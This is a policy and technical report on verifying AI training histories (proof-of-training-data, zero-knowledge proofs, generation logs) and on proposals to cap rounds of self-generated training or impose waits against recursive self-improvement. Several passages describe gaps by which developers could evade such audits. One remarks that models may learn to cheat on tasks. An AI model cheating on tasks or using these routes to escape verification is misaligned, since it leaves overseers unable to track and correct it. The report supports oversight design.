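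Shortening agents' attempts does not always solve the problem. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 90 software tasks. With a limit of 10 tool calls per attempt, GRPO left the success rate at 3%. With a limit of 40 calls and room for longer responses, it raised the rate from 4% to 22%.

Developers can instead make the environment faster. Zhou and colleagues generated artificial tasks with only 50 to 200 data points, which cut the average execution time to under 15 seconds. This made online reinforcement learning practical, and agents trained with it won medals in 20% to 67% more competitions than agents trained with SFT. Developers therefore have the most reason to use a few large rounds when nobody can build a fast substitute for the environment, as with some physical tasks.

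### What remains untested for leading models

None of these experiments compares a few large rounds with continuous refreshing on a leading model. The AppWorld comparison comes closest, but it used one 32-billion-parameter model and 72 training tasks. It also predates the corrected losses that let GRPO learn from four datasets in mathematics. The agent experiments described here did not test those losses with so few refreshes. These losses may work less well on long trajectories, where one changed action can make everything after it irrelevant to the current policy.

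A stronger starting model should need fewer rounds for the same task, but developers can also use it for longer tasks. Under the assumptions of the combination lock, with 10,000 rollouts per round, an agent that chooses correctly 95% of the time would master about 180 new steps per round, and one that chooses correctly 99% of the time would master about 900. A task with 1,000 dependent steps would take the first agent six rounds and the second agent two. These figures illustrate how strongly the number of rounds depends on reliability, but they don't predict the number for any real model.

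Verification may be a bigger obstacle than the number of rounds. Lauffer and colleagues' agent became worse even though every trajectory in its dataset had passed the tests. Longer trajectories can contain more bad steps that the final score misses, and training on a fixed dataset would keep reinforcing those steps until the next refresh, though online training could reinforce them too. A useful experiment would be to train the same leading model on the same long tasks using one, three or ten successive datasets, or continuously refreshed data, with the same rollout budget and verifier throughout.

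## What an auditor can check about a sequence of training runs

If a few large rounds can achieve much of what continuous reinforcement learning does, an auditor needs to know how a developer's training runs connect. Researchers have developed several ways to confirm that a particular dataset produced particular weights, and one of them works with modest overhead on a model with 2 billion parameters. An auditor needs other evidence to find out which model wrote the dataset and how the developer selected its contents, and much of that evidence exists only if the developer records it at the time.

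### Replaying a declared run

A published hash fixes a dataset's content, but the developer could still train on something else. Choi and colleagues designed a protocol called proof of training data to detect this. The developer first hashes every example and combines the hashes with a short random number to produce a seed. The seed determines the order in which the model sees the examples and, if training starts from scratch, the initial weights. Changing one character in the dataset changes the whole order, which makes it very hard to invent a second dataset that produces the same final weights.

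During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at the end of each segment, for instance every 1,000 updates. The auditor later receives a training transcript, which consists of the data, the settings (such as the learning rate) and the saved checkpoints. A cheap test then covers every segment. For an example d and a checkpoint W, it calculates

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out examples) − (loss on d),

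where the loss is the negative log-probability that the model gives to an example. Models fit the examples they have just seen a little better than others, so M jumps at the checkpoint right after the segment that contained d. If there is no jump, the developer may have skipped the example or made up the checkpoint. Running the new tests on 1% of the examples adds about 1.3% to the cost of training.

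For a few segments, the auditor repeats the training itself. Starting from checkpoint W_{i−1}, the auditor trains on the declared data, obtains Ŵ_i, and compares it with the reported W_i:

‖Ŵ_i − W_i‖ / ½(‖Ŵ_i − W_{i−1}‖ + ‖W_i − W_{i−1}‖).

The auditor divides the gap between the two results by the distance the weights moved in that segment. The ratio is rarely exactly zero, because chips round numbers slightly differently each time, so the auditor has to set a tolerance.

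The memorisation test can't reveal undeclared extra data, since the auditor has no copy of it to test. Replay can reveal it, but only in the segments that the auditor repeats, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that small additions may escape both checks. They ran their main experiments on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, trained in a single pass through the data. They also found weaker memorisation near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. They expected the test to need changes for models trained in many passes through less data, which is common in rounds of fine-tuning.

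Shavit makes transcripts part of a wider system of chip inspections. At random times, software built into each chip hashes the part of the model in its memory. The auditor selects chips using a register of chip owners, collects their hashes, and requires a transcript of the training that produced the hashed weights. The developer supplies it on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, where the auditor can replay segments without taking any data away. A hash that matches no transcript reveals an undeclared run. Shavit leaves open how to check transcripts securely and efficiently.

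Both publications exclude online reinforcement learning, but neither restricts who may write a dataset that exists before training starts. Choi and colleagues' version for successive datasets gives each dataset its own seed, so the protocol would certify each of the hypothetical company's three runs in turn.

### Newer protocols and their costs

Later protocols differ mainly in how much of the computation the auditor repeats. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the training software writes a signed record of every update. Each record contains compact fingerprints of the weights before and after the update, a fingerprint of the optimiser's internal state, and a hash of the batch. Each record depends on the one before, so nobody can change one without breaking the chain. The software replays a random 1% of updates to check that they follow the declared procedure. The auditor can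 then ask whether a given text was in the training data.

Liu and Sharma tested this on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The practical version runs an obfuscated program on the developer's own computers and assumes that the developer can't alter or imitate it. That assumption is reasonable for a research leaderboard but weak for a regulator facing a determined company.

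*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The customer publishes the training settings and hashes of the starting checkpoint and dataset. The company then trains, saves its state every 2,000 updates, and commits to all the saved states before a random draw selects 5% of the intervals. Each member of a committee of five people or organisations replays the selected intervals and compares gradients with those from the company's saved state. Honest runs on ten kinds of chip determine how large a difference is acceptable.

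For a run of a million updates on a 24.9-million-parameter part of Qwen3-4B, they estimate an overhead of 14.3%. The committee opens 25 of the run's 500 intervals. It would have about a 93% chance of opening at least one tampered interval if there were 50, but only a 5% chance if there were one. The protocol therefore relies on deposits that the company forfeits if it fails the check. Su and colleagues also tried to change selected model predictions without being detected. This worked in 86% of cases when their version of the memorisation test was the only check, but never against the gradient comparison.

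A zero-knowledge proof is a file that lets an auditor verify that a computation was carried out correctly without seeing the data or weights, or learning anything else about it. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) prove every update of a LoRA run, which trains only a small set of added weights. Each update takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, and the auditor checks the final proof in under 200 milliseconds. Proving a 500-update run, like those in the three-run example, would take 2.3 to 4.3 hours if the developer proved the updates one at a time. The proofs require simplified arithmetic, which worsened the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2 to 3%.

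For the largest models, this kind of audit exists only as a design. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes that developers publish hashes of intermediate results during pre-training while independent devices record the traffic between machines. The auditor later picks random entries from those results, and the developer proves that they follow from the committed weights and data. If an error affects 1% of all entries, the probability that checking 4,605 of them would miss it is 10⁻²⁰.

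They estimate an overhead of 2 to 10% for a model with 405 billion parameters, mostly from forcing the chips to produce identical results every time. They expect a working prototype to take about three years. The riskiest step is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass, which calculates the gradients, in the arithmetic that chips really use. Nobody had yet done this for a full language model.

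| Protocol | What the auditor checks | Scale | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | memorisation in all segments, replay of a few | 124 million parameters in the main tests | 1.3% of training, plus replay |
| Akgül and colleagues | a proof covering every update | LoRA fine-tuning | 16.8–31.2 seconds per update |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | proofs about random entries | not built | 2–10%, estimated for 405 billion parameters |
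| Su and colleagues | replay of 5% of intervals | 24.9 million trained parameters | 14.3%, estimated from measurements |
| Liu and Sharma | signed records, replay of 1% of updates | up to 2 billion parameters | up to 19% more time |

Fine-tuning rounds are often so short that it makes more sense for an auditor to repeat the whole run than to replay a sample of its updates. In a 500-update run, a 1% replay rate checks about five updates. If 100 of the 500 used undeclared data, the chance of replaying at least one of them would be 63%. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training an 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would take one H100 chip about 13 hours at full speed. Once an auditor has found a round, confirming what happened in it therefore takes little compute.

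### What a valid certificate leaves open

If the company in the three-run example obtains a flawless certificate for every run, the auditor knows which weights and data produced each checkpoint, but not that C1 generated D2. If the company also starts each run from C0 instead of the previous checkpoint, the auditor can't trace one run to the next through the weights either.

More detailed certificates have the same gap. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design would let a developer promise before training that a run will contain no reinforcement learning phase, and would enforce that promise at every step. The developer could keep the promise in all three runs, because each consists only of supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset.

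Akgül and colleagues attach a source label to each example and include it in the hash, so a developer can prove that a run respected a limit on some category of data. A regulator could define a category for text written by the developer's own models and cap its share. But the developer assigns the labels, and the proof would still be valid if they were wrong. It guarantees only that the run used examples labelled "human-written" in the permitted proportion. The same paper sketches a version for DPO, so a round of preference training could also be certified.

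One way to get more reliable labels is to have someone other than the developer hold the data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposed a public trust that would supply training data to developers and check that they used nothing else. Such a trust could vouch for where its own data came from. The paper also notes that data written by models could make human data less central. For the datasets in a training round, an auditor would need a way to identify the model that wrote them.

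### Testing which checkpoint wrote the text

A language model assigns a probability to any text, so an auditor who has two checkpoints, A and B, can ask which was more likely to write a dataset. For each token y_t, the auditor calculates the log-probability under both models, given the prompt and the preceding tokens, and adds up the differences:

Λ = Σ_t [log π_A(y_t) − log π_B(y_t)].

If A wrote the text, the average value of Λ is the number of tokens times the KL divergence per token. If this divergence is 0.01 nats, for example, Λ is about 100 nats for 10,000 unedited tokens, which makes the text about e^100 times as probable under A as under B. When two models differ slightly on many tokens, the standard deviation of Λ is roughly the square root of twice its average, or about 14 nats here. Λ would therefore have to fall about seven standard deviations below its average to favour B.

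Checkpoints can be further apart than the assumed figure, which amounts to 5 nats for a 500-token response. Chen and colleagues' self-SFT run on knowledge questions moved the small Llama model by a divergence of 39, although a round that did less damage to other skills would probably move it less.

A single response is weaker evidence than a whole dataset. If the evidence from a 500-token response averages 5 nats, with a standard deviation of about 3, the test would identify the wrong model for roughly 6% of such responses. When a dataset contains responses from several models, the auditor can estimate each model's share from large groups of examples but can't reliably tell which model wrote each one.

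Selection complicates the result, though by a limited amount. If a filter keeps 5% of A's responses, each kept response is 20 times as common in the dataset as in A's raw output. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so the shift is 3 nats per response. The filter would also have selected from B's responses, and only the difference matters. If α_A and α_B are the shares that pass, the corrected total is

Λ + m log(α_B/α_A),

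where m is the number of responses. For 20 responses of 500 tokens each, with pass rates of 5% for A and 10% for B, the correction is 14 nats. In the extreme case where everything B writes would pass, it is 60 nats. That is still less than the 100 nats in the example, but with 100 responses of 100 tokens each, the same extreme case would give 300 nats and could reverse an uncorrected result. An auditor who has the verifier can estimate both pass rates by sampling from the two checkpoints.

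Training a model on a dataset also raises the probability the model gives that dataset. C1 would therefore usually give D1 a higher probability than C0 did, even though C0 wrote it. The timestamp on D1 rules out C1 as the source, because C1 didn't exist when the company hashed the dataset. The auditor should compare only checkpoints that existed before the timestamp and had not been trained on D1.

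If C1 has learned the filtered distribution perfectly, an auditor can't tell from the text which model wrote it, even in principle. C1's outputs then have exactly the same distribution as C0's correct outputs, so the corrected total is zero whichever model wrote them. In that case, switching from C0 to C1 changed only the number of attempts it took to build the next dataset. That number can help identify the model. With 64 attempts per task, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts covers only about 6% of the tasks, so a dataset that covers 73% must have come from a model that succeeds more often.

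The test also depends on a complete list of candidates. Having 1,000 candidates raises the evidence needed by only about 7 nats, but some candidate will always fit best, even if the model that generated the text isn't on the list. To detect this, the auditor can check whether the text's average loss under the best-fitting model equals that model's entropy, as it should for the model's own unfiltered output. This check is much less sensitive than the comparison. If the loss varies by about 1 nat from token to token, an excess of 0.01 nats per token would be hard to distinguish from noise over 10,000 tokens and would become clear only over a million or so.

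Rewriting the text weakens all of these tests, because they measure its wording. An incomplete prompt also weakens them. For instance, the model that generated the text may assign it a low probability if the prompt omits the hint used in STaR's rationalization.

### Recomputing outputs from a log

An auditor has less to infer if the developer keeps a log of how each output was generated. For each attempt, the log would contain the hash of the checkpoint, the full prompt, the random seed, the sampling settings, the software version, the output and its score. Sampling with the same weights, seed and settings has a single correct result, so the auditor can load the checkpoint, repeat the sampling and check whether it produces the logged text.

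Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose an extension to reinforcement learning in which the developer commits to the policy, the seeds, the sampling settings and the reward. If the reward comes from a program, such as a set of software tests, the auditor can run it again. If it comes from a trained model, that model also needs a verified training history. They recommend starting with mathematics and code, where a program can do the scoring. The policy is easier to check in separate rounds than in continuous training, because one frozen checkpoint generates each round's whole dataset and the developer has to keep only that copy.

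Rounding differences cause trouble here too, because a tiny one can change a token and everything after it, making an honest log look false. The auditor can avoid this by feeding the logged text to the checkpoint and checking whether the seed would have picked each token given the logged tokens before it. A difference then affects only that token, and the auditor can allow a few mismatches at near-ties. The alternative is to make the calculations exactly repeatable. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this adds 1.6 to 8.2% overhead when training a 7-billion-parameter model, mostly from the backward pass, which generation doesn't need.

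The auditor can check a log by recomputing a random sample of its entries. If all n sampled entries reproduce correctly, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of the log's entries are false. The hypothetical company's first round had 80,000 attempts. If the auditor recomputed 300 of them and all matched the log, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1%, or 800 attempts, were false.

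The log has to include the rejected attempts. Without them, the auditor can't distinguish training on everything a model wrote from training on the best 5%, and selection produced most of the improvement in Corrêa and colleagues' Blocksworld experiment. With the full log, the auditor can rerun the verifier on a sample and confirm that the kept attempts passed and the rest failed. The developer should also commit to the log as the attempts are made, because someone assembling it later could leave out inconvenient entries.

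An auditor can also find links between runs by searching the logs. If the developer hashes every output that its models produce for training, the auditor can look for the same hashes in later datasets. Liu and Sharma use a second kind of hash that lets an auditor search the training record for fragments of text. This search would still find a match if a heading had been added or the format changed, but not if the text had been substantially rewritten.

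Users publish outputs they like to the web, and no developer can supply a log of those choices. For a model trained on that text, the auditor could use only the likelihood test, and many people may have edited the text.

### Accounting for computing time

Generation leaves traces in the use of chips. For a model with N parameters, a common approximation is 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to train on one. If the developer keeps a share α of the generated tokens and trains on them for E epochs, then

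generation / training ≈ 1/(3αE).

Generation uses one third as much compute as training when a model trains for one epoch on everything it wrote, and 6.7 times as much when only 5% of that text is kept. If a developer declares no selection but used seven times as much compute for generation as for training, an auditor has reason to ask for an explanation. The auditor would first have to subtract the compute used to generate responses for customers.

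The chip logs in Shavit's system could show which model was generating text. Chips that generate text hold the model's weights in memory, just as training chips do, and Shavit suggests that auditors could check those weights in a similar way. A hash of the weights taken during generation would link a specific checkpoint to the time it was in use.

However, a round uses little compute compared with a large developer's total capacity. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters makes a million attempts at long tasks, each 50,000 tokens long. Generating these attempts takes about 10²² operations, or 116 days on one H100 at full speed. For a company with 100,000 such chips, that is about 0.1% of one day's capacity. Real generation runs well below full speed and so takes a larger share, but even ten times as much could be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

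Random inspections also have difficulty catching small training runs. Shavit calculates that catching a training run the size of GPT-3's among 100,000 chips, with 90% probability and within 30 days, would take about 24,300 chip inspections a year. By the same formula, catching a computation of 10²² operations would take about 760,000 inspections a year, or more than seven per chip. Shavit intended the system for the largest training runs and explicitly excludes small-scale training. An auditor can therefore use computing records to check a declared log, but not to rule out an undeclared round.

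### A graph of checkpoints and datasets

With these checks, an auditor can draw a graph of a developer's checkpoints and datasets. An arrow runs from a checkpoint to each dataset it helped generate, from each dataset to the checkpoint that was trained on it, and from the starting weights of a run to its final weights. The auditor confirms the arrows into a checkpoint by replaying the training run, and the arrows into a dataset with logs, recomputation and likelihood tests. The graph has no loops because every arrow points forward in time.

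The number of rounds behind a model is the largest number of model-written datasets on any path that leads to it. The auditor can calculate it one point at a time:

- r = 0 for a dataset that people wrote;
- r(D) = 1 + the largest r(C) among the checkpoints that wrote examples in D;
- r(C) = the larger of r(starting weights) and the largest r(D) among the datasets used in the run.

If C0 has a value of 0, then D1 and C1 have a value of 1, D2 and C2 have 2, and D3 and C3 have 3. Restarting from C0 doesn't change these values, because the datasets still connect the checkpoints. The length of the longest chain can differ greatly from the number of declared runs.

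| Sequence | Declared runs | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|
| Three-run example, continuing or restarting | 3 | 3 |
| Three fine-tunes of C0 on separate datasets that C0 wrote | 3 | 1 |
| ReST, one Grow step with four separately declared Improve steps | 4 | 1 |
| RFT on pooled solutions from several models trained only on human data | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO with 1,024 successive datasets | 1 | 1,024 |

The length of the longest chain doesn't distinguish a dataset with one model-written example from a dataset that is entirely model-written. It would also be high for almost any model trained on recent web text. Each arrow should therefore be labelled with the share of tokens it represents and whether a score determined the selection. The auditor can then recalculate the longest chain using only arrows above some token share.

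Models from other companies cause a similar problem. If a developer trains on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, the chain includes every refresh in R1's reinforcement learning, which could add hundreds or thousands to the count. The auditor may have no access to records of that training. Marking which company trained each generating model would at least separate the refreshes in the developer's own loop from those inherited from other companies' models.

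### What goes wrong when a record is missing

Most gaps in the records make the chain look shorter than it is.

| Missing record | Resulting error |
|---|---|
| Hash of the starting weights | The auditor treats a continued model as a new one and loses the rounds behind it |
| Dataset hash with a timestamp | Continuous reinforcement learning could pass as one round |
| Training transcript | The declared dataset may not be the one that produced the weights, so arrows may be false |
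| Author of each example | The chain breaks at that dataset, and later rounds start again from zero |
| Full prompt, seed and sampling settings | Recomputation fails, and the likelihood test may name the wrong author |
| Rejected attempts and their scores | The auditor can't tell selected data from a plain copy of the model's output |
| Verifier program or weights | The auditor can't repeat the selection or see whether the judge descends from the policy |
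| Weights of the generating checkpoint | Neither recomputation nor the likelihood test is possible |
| Complete list of chips and runs | Whole branches of the graph may be absent |

Keeping the checkpoints that generated each round's data takes relatively little storage. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model at about 810 gigabytes, so the checkpoints for 15 rounds would take up about 12 terabytes. Their own protocol would store 81 terabytes to keep just the last 100 updates of a run available for checking.

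Undeclared computers are a harder problem, because a dataset made on one can enter the monitored system with no record of how it was produced. The auditor can replay the training run that used the dataset and check it against known checkpoints, but can't recompute the dataset itself. Shavit notes that by 2023 manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which lacked the necessary security features and might be impossible for governments to locate.

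An auditor with incomplete records can still report a range for the number of rounds. The auditor finds the lower bound by treating every example of unknown origin as human-written, and the upper bound by assuming that the developer's most advanced checkpoint at the time wrote each one. In the three-run example, if the company can't document who wrote D2, the lower bound for C3 is two rounds when each run continued from the last and one when each restarted from C0. The upper bound is three in both cases, if the auditor knows of every checkpoint the company had.

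## Proposals to limit the number of rounds

An auditor with good records can count the rounds of training a model has had, but a law limiting them would also have to define a round and set a maximum. Four recent proposals would regulate the size of a training run, the records kept about it, the abilities of the resulting model, or the time before its use, but none appears to define or count rounds.

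### What the proposals regulate

One draft international treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and any post-training run of more than 10²³. Governments would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to an international agency before the runs start, submit the training code, and give the agency's staff supervised access to all the data. Smaller runs would need neither a report nor approval.

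These thresholds apply to each run separately, so a developer could chain together any number of small runs. In the earlier example of a million long attempts by a model with 100 billion active parameters, generation takes about 10²² operations, and training once on the best 5% of the text takes 1.5 × 10²¹. If only training counts, the developer never has to report a round. If generation counts too, each round is just large enough to report, and eight rounds together would stay under the post-training limit. The article on training does not specify whether generation counts or whether successive runs are added together.

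The treaty could slow rounds down for the runs it does cover. A run may go ahead if the agency has not responded within 30 days, but the agency can extend that period. The requirement for access to all data could also work like the commitment rule, since nobody can inspect rollouts that don't exist yet, but this is a strict reading that the article does not spell out.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, lists rules that rival governments might agree on. One would require developers to commit all checkpoints and their intermediate training data to at least one independent body, without revealing the contents. This would help record rounds but would not limit their number. Developers could make the commitments during training, so continuous reinforcement learning would remain legal.

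A separate rule in the same list might affect rounds more. It would require approval of every AI system before deployment, even inside the company, possibly after a standard set of tests. The draft does not address whether using a checkpoint to write training data counts as internal deployment. If it does, every round would have to wait for approval.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would regulate AI systems by what they can do. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary mentions no training method. The bill would also make it illegal to develop,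 possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion article in Reason.

A model could acquire that trait after one round, after a thousand or through pre-training alone, so the ban would apply regardless of the number of rounds. But the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, which could in principle include a cap on rounds. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress.

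Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Reason points out that the bill uses this term once and never defines it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. In a training round, by contrast, people usually choose the tasks, the verifier and the schedule, and the model only writes the data, so a ban on recursive self-improvement would leave most rounds legal. A cap on rounds would also not prevent recursive self-improvement, because AI agents could design a better successor and train it entirely on human text, without any rounds.

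### Waiting periods

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the proposal that comes closest to limiting how quickly one model can help improve the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation. Under this proposal, a significantly more capable frontier model could not help improve its successor until a waiting period had passed. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited in the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which could grow over time.

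Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls a 14-day wait wholly inadequate and imagines six more generations of Anthropic's models after recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits would total 84 days at 14 days each, or 12 to 18 months at 60 to 90 days each.

The effect of a wait on the pace of training rounds depends on when it starts. Anthropic's version begins after the company has trained a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and it bars using that model in research to make future models more capable. A developer could therefore run six rounds while building one model and wait only once, at the end. To cover those rounds, the law would have to treat each round's final checkpoint as a separate model.

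The capability test would also need to add up small gains across rounds. In Pang and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, a rule requiring a wait after any round that gained at least five points would have applied only to the first of the four rounds, although the other three added 8.5 points in total.

### A legal definition of a round

The following definition is analysis and does not come from any of the proposals. A developer completes a round when it trains a model on a dataset that meets three conditions:

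- a model trained by the developer or an affiliate wrote some of the outputs in it;
- a person, program or model scored, ranked or selected those outputs for quality on the developer's behalf, and the training uses the result;
- those outputs exceed either a set share of the training tokens or a set absolute number.

A model's round count is the length of the longest chain of such datasets behind it, as in the auditor's graph. A new dataset begins whenever newer weights start generating the data, even if the developer declares the whole process a single run.

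A company that trains each year's model on the best answers of the previous one completes one round a year. Exempting these rounds from a limit would be arbitrary, because the process is the same as in a weekly loop. But if they count, a lifetime cap of three rounds would block the fourth successor, however slowly the company worked. Resetting the count whenever a developer starts from new weights would not solve the problem, because the selected data can transfer the earlier gains to the new model. A limit of three rounds in any 12 months would allow the yearly releases and stop a weekly loop after its third round.

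**Web text written by earlier models.** The definition excludes answers that users chose to publish, the case Corrêa and colleagues describe, because nobody selected them on the developer's behalf. This is a gap, but closing it would mean counting almost any model trained on recent web text as the product of a round. Answers that users rated in the developer's own product do count, because the developer collects the ratings and can log them.

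**Data from a sibling model.** Suppose a company trains separate models for coding and mathematics, both on human data. It then trains the mathematics model on the coding model's best solutions, and the coding model on the mathematics model's best solutions. Neither model has learned from its own output, so a definition limited to a model's own earlier checkpoints would count no rounds, although the chain contains two. Data from an unrelated company's model falls outside the definition, but two companies could run the same loop by taking turns training on each other's outputs, so the term "affiliate" should include partners in such an exchange.

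A dataset generated by one frozen checkpoint counts as one round, whether it contains a thousand rollouts or a billion. This is correct because the policy that generated the data never changed, but the number of rounds therefore doesn't measure how much a model learns in each one. If the developer trains a temporary checkpoint on the first half of the dataset and uses it to generate the second half, the dataset contains two rounds, even if it has a single hash.

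The requirement for selection also has a drawback, because training without selection can still improve a model. In the Blocksworld control, such training produced roughly a quarter of the gain. Dropping the requirement would extend the limit to this kind of training, but also to a company that uses its model to translate or summarise documents for a training set.

### Five limits compared

A regulator could limit several quantities other than the number of rounds. The comparison below is also analysis.

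| Limit on | What it bounds | Ordinary work it could block | Record needed to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | how often selected outputs feed back into training | assistants built in many rounds, such as Llama 3 | author of every dataset, starting weights of every run |
| Time between rounds | speed of the loop | quick repairs to a faulty model | the same, with timestamps |
| Rollouts generated per rollout kept | strength of filtering in one round | collecting rare solutions to hard problems | log of all attempts, including rejected ones |
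| Share of scored self-generated data | make-up of each dataset | training in fields with little human data | source and selection label for every example |
| Compute spent on generation | total search over all rounds | large synthetic datasets | log of which model generated what, on which chips |

These limits would work quite differently from one another if applied to the published experiments. The figures below are calculated from the numbers of prompts and samples in each experiment.

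| Experiment | Rounds | Rollouts generated | Generated per rollout kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original RFT, 7-billion-parameter model | 1 | about 750,000 | 19 |
| RFT in three rounds (Chaudhry) | 3 | 14,016 | 1.8 |
| ReST-EM on MATH | 3 | about 720,000 | at least 3.2 |
| Iterative DPO on GSM8K | 4 | about 900,000 | at least 1.5 |
| μ-GRPO, four datasets | 4 | about 1 million | 1 |
| GRPO, 1,024 datasets | 1,024 | about 1 million | 1 |

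A cap of three rounds would have allowed the first three experiments in full. It would have stopped iterative DPO before its last round, which added half a point. It would also have ruled out μ-GRPO with four datasets, but on Qwen2.5-Math-7B the version with two datasets came within 1.2 points of standard GRPO with 1,024. On these single-answer tasks, then, developers would have lost little performance under the cap. Meta would have had to stop post-training Llama 3 halfway through, although nobody knows how much the last three rounds contributed.

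A minimum interval would still allow all of these experiments, but it would delay some far more than others. With 60 days between rounds, the three waits in a four-dataset run would take six months. STaR's 36 rounds on GSM8K would take almost six years, and GRPO with 1,024 datasets would take about 168 years. Llama 3's six rounds would take at least ten months. The rule should bar the checkpoint from generating training data during the wait, as Anthropic's version seems to. If it only spaced out the training dates, the developer could spend the 60 days building a much larger dataset.

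The limit on rollouts generated for each one kept would have a perverse result. A maximum of four would have blocked the original RFT experiment, which had one round, but allowed GRPO with 1,024 rounds. GRPO trains on failures as well as successes, so it keeps every rollout and selects through the scores. A better version would limit the number of rollouts scored per prompt, whether or not the developer kept them. This limit would need to cover all rounds combined, because a developer could otherwise return to the same prompt with a newer model.

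Developers can easily lower the share of self-generated data. In the original RFT experiment, the model had written about 84% of the solutions, and in the other five experiments, the models being trained generated all the rollouts. A 50% limit would have blocked all six as they were run, but a developer could comply by adding human-written text on unrelated subjects, paying only for the extra training. The definition above therefore includes an absolute number as well as a share.

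A limit on generation compute would treat GRPO and μ-GRPO alike, because they generated the same number of rollouts despite very different numbers of refreshes. Such a limit would still target the right part of the process. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that generating and scoring rollouts makes up most of the work in reinforcement learning, and that training on only the most informative 5% of rollouts gives similar progress. A threshold that counts only training compute would therefore miss most of the work. For robots, even generation compute is a poor measure, because practice time is the expensive part.

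This limit would also be difficult to enforce using compute totals alone. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that knowing a model's total training compute, or the split between training and other use, is not enough to rule out covert development. It calls for evidence that identifies every individual computation. An inspector would need at least enough detail to distinguish training rollouts from answers to customers.

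A developer limited to a few rounds will make them larger, and one limited to a fixed number of rollouts will spread them over more rounds, so capping selection requires both limits. If selection compounds perfectly, 32 rollouts per prompt, split evenly across rounds, can produce the equivalent of best-of-32 in one round, best-of-256 in two and best-of-4,096 in four. Limiting the developer to 32 rollouts per prompt and two rounds would therefore cap selection at the equivalent of best-of-256.

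### Arguments for a cap

None of the four proposals includes an argument for capping the number of rounds, so the case for a cap has to rely on arguments for related rules and on the experimental results.

The most practical advantage of limiting the number of rounds is that it leaves time for inspection. One frozen checkpoint generates all of a round's data, so evaluators can test that checkpoint and examine the dataset before anyone trains on it. They might find that the model has learned to cheat on one kind of task and stop the cheating from spreading to others. They could do this for every round if there were three a year, but could check only a sample of 1,024 refreshes made over a few days. Amodei's framework, as Parekh summarises it, would let government or licensed testers block internal training as well as releases, and the end of a round would be a natural time to use that power.

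Evaluators could also pause a continuous run every few hundred updates and test the latest checkpoint, so the benefit comes from the compulsory stop, and rounds are just a convenient place for it. A cap without a minimum interval would not guarantee time for testing, since a developer could complete three rounds in three days. The time needed may also grow. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. At that rate, a fixed wait would cover about twice as much progress as before.

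A cap would also limit how many times a model can build on what it has just learned. This limit matters most if long agent tasks, which the commitment rule is meant to address, resemble the combination lock, where training in fewer rounds requires far more rollouts. But a regulator would have to lower the cap as models became more reliable.

Finally, rounds can be counted. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suggests that a fully closed loop of AI improving AI is a more important and more tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds. He is concerned with a process that involves no humans, and a training round usually involves some. Still, a cap with an inspection after every round would guarantee some of the human checks that he considers essential for staying in control. Missing records usually make the count too low, but the law could presume that any model-written text of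 unknown origin came from the developer's most advanced checkpoint, which would give developers a reason to keep complete logs.

### Arguments against a cap

The most serious objection is that developers can move the selection into fewer, larger rounds, as the four-dataset GRPO experiments did without much loss. A defender of the cap could reply that larger rounds leave more evidence and that a limit on generation would restrict them. But a defender who makes this reply concedes that a cap on rounds would do little alone. The regulator would also need the detailed generation logs from the start, which removes much of the appeal of a simple count.

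A cap would also restrict training on selected model output, which is routine. Meta and DeepSeek have both done it, and developers use the same loop to make models more honest or less likely to help with dangerous requests. A strict cap could prevent a company that had used up its rounds from correcting a harmful flaw. Anthropic's waiting period exempts safety and security work, and a cap could do the same. But the exemption would be hard to police, because some training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, improves both safety and usefulness. A narrower exemption could cover only repairs that an outside evaluator had approved in advance.

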